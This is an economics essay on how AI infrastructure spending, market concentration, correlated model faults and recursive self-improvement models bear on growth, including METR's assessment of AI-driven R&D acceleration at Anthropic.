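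*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, 2026) collects the capital spending of the five companies that build most AI infrastructure. The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for 2026 are forecasts available in June, and those for 2027 are the paper's own estimates, since no company had published formal guidance for that year.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
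|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Total as a percentage of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

In July 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its spending plan for the year to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion. These changes bring the 2026 total to about $795 billion, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Telecommunications investment reached about 1.5 per cent of GDP at the peak of the industry's boom in the late 1990s.

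The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some spending outside the United States. They leave out smaller data-centre builders, including xAI and CoreWeave, which together added about $38 billion in 2025.

Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that concentration is built into this way of developing AI. Better models need more computing power and data, which only large companies can afford, and their success brings in the money and data for the next model. On this view, new competitors won't gradually erode the leaders' position as they might in another industry.

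The argument explains why there are few suppliers better than why there would be only one. Suppose customers pay AI companies $200 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each company must spend $40 billion a year to keep its models among the best. At most five companies can cover their costs. If the cost of keeping up doubles while the market stays the same size, only two can. If both double, five can again. The number of suppliers therefore depends on whether development costs grow faster than the market, not just on how large those costs are.

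The present number of AI suppliers may also be temporary. Frost and colleagues cite research on the life cycle of innovative industries, in which many firms compete fiercely at first and most later leave.

### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

A few companies are spending so much on AI that people have asked whether the American economy would be growing without them. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment supplied about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth in US GDP over the year to the last quarter of 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

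Part of the gap comes from what each estimate counts as AI. The five companies' capital spending equalled 1.2 per cent of US GDP in 2025, but Frost and colleagues put AI-related investment at 4.9 per cent. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, uses categories that make up 7.7 per cent of GDP. These include all software and all research and development, so a drug company's laboratory counts as AI-related investment.

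These categories were growing long before the AI boom. EPI finds that they added about 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. It attributes only the difference, about 0.35 points, to AI.

Imports also matter, because statisticians subtract them from spending when they calculate GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $60 million of it on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million. EPI suggests that a third or more of the equipment may come from abroad.

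The choice of period matters because the same contribution is a larger share of weak growth than of strong growth. The next table uses invented figures, in which AI-related investment adds 1.2 points to growth, of which 0.4 is normal, and imports make up a third of the spending.

| What counts as AI's contribution | Points of growth | Share if GDP grows by 1.3% | Share if GDP grows by 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
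| All AI-related investment | 1.2 | 92% | 55% |
| The same, minus imports | 0.8 | 62% | 36% |
| Only the excess over normal, minus imports | 0.53 | 41% | 24% |

The same spending can therefore account for a quarter of growth or nearly all of it. The bottom row is the best guide to what the AI boom added directly, so the lower published estimates are more believable. But no row shows how much the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the builders, electricity and money would have gone to other projects.

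The calculation also leaves out what people spend because AI has raised the value of their shares. EPI estimates that if American share prices fell by a quarter relative to earnings, households would lose about $10 trillion and cut their spending by about $200 billion a year, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. All of these figures measure spending on building AI or spending that results from it, and don't show whether firms that use AI have become more productive.

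### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter try to infer future productivity from the investment itself. If the five companies are not wasting their money, they must expect AI to produce enough to pay for it. The method is to calculate how much more productive the AI industry would have to become. Their formula for its output is

output = *z*<sup>2/3</sup> × *K*<sup>1/3</sup>

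Here *K* is capital and *z* is productivity. A company adds capital until the gain from another dollar's worth only just covers its wear and the return that investors require. In this formula, that gain depends only on the ratio of *K* to *z*, so if *z* becomes *J* times as large, companies want *J* times as much capital.

Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, and if that just replaced what they lost, they had 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Suppose *z* then jumps. Between 2024 and 2027, the companies must replace a quarter of the old capital, expand to the new level, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years:

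total investment = 620 × (0.25 + (*J* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *J*)

Spending in the table for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives a *J* of about 2.7. Since *z* has an exponent of two-thirds, TFP in the AI industry roughly doubles if its workforce stays the same. Output rises 2.7-fold once the companies have installed the extra capital.

The higher plans announced in July barely change the result. The 2027 estimate matters more, because it makes up 44 per cent of the total. If spending that year only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, *J* would be 2.4. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and continued unchanged, AI spending would have grown from a smaller base, and *J* would be 4.4.

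For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter suppose that a further jump of the same size has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
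| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

In the arithmetic behind the table, AI starts with about 3.1 of every 100 units of national output. One jump raises that to about 8.4 units, so GDP grows by about 5 per cent. After three jumps it is about 60 units, and GDP has grown by almost 60 per cent in total.

Only the first jump comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 per cent probability because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that value, and they assumed later jumps would be as large as the first. The 58 per cent figure therefore shows what would follow from two more jumps, but the companies' accounts contain no evidence that they are coming.

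Wachter and Wachter also assume that the first jump is sudden. Actual investment has accelerated over several years, but they treat this as a single event to keep the calculation simple. Steady improvement in AI could justify the same total spending, so their result doesn't show that progress is lumpy.

Their model also adds AI's output to everyone else's and assumes that its price doesn't fall as it becomes plentiful. Baqaee and Farhi's work suggests that this overstates the value of AI's output when other inputs are scarce. If AI produces analyses faster than laboratories can test the ideas in them, each further analysis is worth less. On the other hand, the model leaves out any productivity gains that AI brings to the rest of the economy.

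Wachter and Wachter also derive a long-run growth rate of about 7 per cent a year from share prices. Dividends on large American companies equal 1.06 per cent of their share prices, and the paper assumes that investors require a return of about 8 per cent, so dividends must grow by about 7 per cent a year to make up the difference. The model produces this rate if there is a 4 per cent chance each year of a 2.7-fold jump. The calculation omits the money that companies return to shareholders by buying back shares, so the implied growth in total profits is probably too high.

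The main difficulty is that investment reflects managers' expectations, which can be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers then needed. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

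This doesn't fully answer the objection. Oracle might expect its sales to grow sixfold because it thinks AI will become much more useful, or because it thinks it will take customers from Amazon. All five companies can plan to take customers from one another, but they can't all succeed. So the 2.7-fold figure is a reasonable measure of the industry's optimism but much weaker evidence of what AI will produce. Daron Acemoglu estimated which work tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, and he expects AI to add only about 0.7 per cent to TFP over ten years.

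### How long a lead lasts

The top model on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held the top place for about seven weeks. This turnover suggests that no company was pulling away from the others, since a company with a growing lead should stay at the top. If some of these changes were a company overtaking its own model, companies kept the lead for longer than individual models did.

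Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months on the index. At the recent rate of progress, that is about 5 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Frost and colleagues also report that in early 2026 the head of Google DeepMind thought Chinese models were rapidly closing the gap with American ones.

Competitors have repeatedly matched the leading AI company within weeks or months, even though companies no longer publish many of their methods. This is good evidence that a breakthrough doesn't guarantee a lasting lead.

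Frequent changes at the top don't require many suppliers, however, since three companies taking turns in the lead would produce them as well as thirty. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company's best system would not appear if the company kept it for its own use.

A four-month lag can also matter more than it sounds. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, an open model four months behind the best closed model can handle tasks only half as long. This may make no difference for drafting letters, but it could be decisive for finding weaknesses in a rival's computer systems.

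Open models do the most to keep the number of suppliers high. Any company with enough computers can offer one to customers, which limits what the leaders can charge for slightly better models. But if the cost of training open models keeps rising, their developers may stop giving them away, and the four-month gap could widen without any breakthrough by the leaders.

### When many firms rent the same model

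If a bakery, a bank and a haulage company all rent the same AI model, one fault can disrupt all three in the same week, and such disruptions no longer average out across the economy. Frost and colleagues advise financial authorities to monitor how far the economy depends on the same models, cloud services and computing hardware.

Suppose half of national output comes from firms that rely on AI, and each model has a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault in any year. Such a fault costs the firms using that model 2 per cent of their yearly output. In the next table, the models have equal market shares and their faults are independent.

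| Number of models | Average yearly loss of GDP | Volatility from faults | Chance of losing a full 1% of GDP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

Having more suppliers spreads the loss over time without reducing the average. With only four models, the worst case is a thousand times rarer than with one. The benefit disappears if the models all fail together, for example because they run in the same data centres or depend on chips from the same factory. An economy with dozens of AI companies could still resemble the star pattern that Acemoglu and colleagues described, with a chip manufacturer at its centre.

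The correlation formula implies that a shared problem can move GDP noticeably even if its effect on each firm is small. Outages are easy to notice, but if thousands of lenders used the same model and it underestimated a risk, they might all make the same kind of bad loans for years before anyone found out.

Improvements, like faults, can reach many firms at once. An update that makes the work done by rented models 10 per cent more productive raises output by about 0.2 per cent if the models do 2 per cent of firms' work, and by about 3 per cent if they do 30 per cent. Some of this gain would come gradually, because firms would need to reorganise. Most firms still make only limited use of AI, so for now neither faults nor updates are likely to change GDP much.

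The investment boom is a more immediate reason for firms to rise and fall together. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI works as well as the companies expected in 2027 but no further jump arrives, so they need only replace old equipment. Their investment settles at $441 billion a year, about $650 billion below the 2027 estimate. That fall would equal 2 per cent of GDP before subtracting imports. Builders, chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers would all lose orders at about the same time, because so much of their growth depends on the plans of five companies.

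## Whether AI that improves AI would cause a sudden jump

AI companies now use their models to help develop better ones. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate even after spending on AI stops growing.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement".

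The argument for a sudden jump doesn't depend on any large innovations. Hanson expects many small innovations to keep rival projects close together, but if each one makes the next come sooner, a project with a small lead might still get far ahead of the others.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to AI research without humans. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask more narrowly whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

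### When feedback leads to acceleration

Growth economists often describe research with the equation

yearly gain in *A* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries provide useful tools, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

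With a fixed number of human researchers, growth accelerates only if φ is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

Now suppose that AI does the research, and that a system twice as good does twice as much of it. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

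growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*<sup>λ + φ − 1</sup>

As the technology improves, growth speeds up if λ + φ is more than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. The next table shows how long each doubling takes when the first takes a year.

| Doubling | λ + φ = 0.5 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
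| Fifth | 4 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| Tenth | 23 years | 12 months | 16 days |
| All ten together | 75 years | 10 years | 3 years 4 months |

Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Even when machines design better machines, each improvement could be harder than the last, as in the first column. In the last column, *A* reaches infinity after about 41 months, so in reality something, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow its growth before then.

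Small innovations can produce the explosive path just as well as large ones. If each improves the technology by 1 per cent, ten doublings take about 700 innovations. The first innovation takes six days, and the last takes less than five hours.

### Less warning, but no jump

Even on the explosive path, technology passes through every intermediate level, but people have less time to react. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 1,024 times its present level, and people notice the problem when it reaches an eighth of that level. They then have about 50 years to respond if λ + φ is 0.5, three years if it is 1, and ten weeks if it is 1.5.

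The explosive path looks more sudden when people measure it less often. At yearly intervals, the levels are 1, 2, 5.8 and 68. Someone who extrapolated the second year's growth would expect 17 after the third year, so the actual figure is about 1.3 years ahead of the trend. With monthly measurements, the same point is less than a week ahead.

The early signs are also hard to see in noisy test scores, because the fading and explosive paths stay within about 3 per cent of the steady one throughout the first year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes from a mathematical model that AI progress could start to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate.

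### What would keep the gains in one project

An explosion could happen in many projects at once. To see when it would favour a single leader, suppose two projects follow the same path, with one always three months ahead. At first, the leader's technology is about a fifth better. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, that advantage has fallen below 1 per cent if λ + φ is 0.5, and is unchanged if λ + φ is 1. If λ + φ is 1.5, the leader's technology is by then 11 times as good as its rival's.

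Small differences in skill could therefore turn into large differences in power, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. But the calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and has the same amount of computing power.

Secrecy would help a leader keep its advantage. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic had not released three models it finished training between July and October 2026. But a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue.

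Computing power could limit even a very secretive project. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

AI ability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of computing available for training. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves ability at 100 until the project gets more computing. If real AI works even roughly like this, a small group with excellent algorithms could not advance rapidly without being noticed, because it would also need a huge number of chips. A company that already had far more chips than its rivals could stay ahead even if they stole its algorithms.

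### If nine-tenths of the work became instant

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 on programming and analysis and 10 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the programming and analysis instant, the project takes 10 days. It is ten times faster, and no improvement in the AI can make it faster still unless the experiments also speed up. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

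where *s* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster that work becomes.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work is 10 times faster | That work is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain from automation comes at the end. Making the first half of the work instant only doubles the overall speed, but going from 90 to 99 per cent increases it tenfold. A steady rise in the share of automated work could therefore have little effect for years and then a very large one.

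Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in 2017. In their model, automation can make growth accelerate, even explosively. But if people need many different things and can't easily replace one with another, growth depends on whatever remains hard to improve, as the goods machines make become cheap and spending shifts towards the rest.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the hard-to-improve tasks "weak links". They estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of US machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The gains from automating a task therefore grow gradually. A machine that matches a worker when it takes over a task will be about twice as productive as that worker 23 years later. They attribute about half of past economic growth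 to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. By the formula above, if software is 2 per cent of the economy, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

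### Whether the slow tasks stay slow

One reply is that AI may soon do the remaining tasks too. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, who thinks automation will come sooner, expects at least 30 per cent by then in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At the other extreme, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results from Jones and Tonetti in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040.

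The formula for weak links can't settle this disagreement. It shows how much the remaining tasks matter, but not how long they will remain.

Another reply is that researchers can work around a shortage. If they lack the computing power for large experiments, they might choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or catch more mistakes beforehand. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 if a process needs its inputs in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

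Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important to research. AI then makes thinking unlimited, while the number of experiments stays the same. If the elasticity σ is below 1, the largest possible speed-up is 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>:

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | Unlimited |

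Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate how easily the work of human researchers can replace experimental computing. The speed-up probably has a limit, but that limit could be anywhere from modest to enormous. In a 2026 research note for METR, two of the group wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

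Acceleration could also start and then stop. For example, if a program uses a chip at half its full efficiency, better code can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than others, which could produce temporary spurts. Progress might also accelerate mainly in areas where computers can check the answers, such as software and mathematics, and much less in the wider economy.

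### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure AI ability.

In their data, research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace. They estimate that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

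The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after an improvement of roughly 16 points since early 2025, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

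Feedback below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. At 9 per cent per point, each extra 1 per cent of progress leads to about 0.56 per cent more, which leads to another 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing kept growing as before, progress could eventually become more than twice as fast without being self-sustaining.

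The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer figure from Anson Ho, who thinks algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 per cent per point, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

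### What AI does at the leading companies

Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

These figures come from the company's own analysis of Slack messages and other internal records. They measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.4 times as fast. But Claude may also speed up much of the other work, since it led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the total.

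Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–24. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the increase still implies researchers more than doubled their output, but others at METR disagree.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its AI agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates.

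The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each type and the failures were independent, an agent would complete all three about 7 per cent of the time. People still have to handle many of the weak links.

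Outside tests suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best agents achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one invention, so it doesn't show how AI would do on others.

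AI has also contributed little to a contest where progress comes in small steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, or about 4.4 per cent per improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the program further, but they made only small gains. The models started from a version that people had already improved many times, which made further progress harder.

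*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly collect all the fruit it can reach and then slow down, but progress would continue if those apples helped researchers build a taller robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, found that AI systems can sometimes get better at improving themselves, but that no study had shown them doing so at a reliably increasing pace.

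### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August 2026 that its models had not reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

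METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If both estimates are right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

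The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The data come mostly from tasks with clear answers. The estimate also depends heavily on the unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, points out that the public models alone could fit a single step up followed by progress at the old rate.

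Anthropic's employees reported a much larger gain than METR measured. Those who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They may have exaggerated, but bottlenecks could also explain the gap. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be only twice as fast.

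Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress appeals to investors. But admitting that it had reached its own threshold would require the company to adopt stricter safeguards.

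METR estimated a faster rate of progress, not a jump in its level. After a year at twice the old pace, Anthropic's models have gradually moved about one year ahead of their earlier trend. If the pace doubled again for the following year, they would be four years ahead of that trend.
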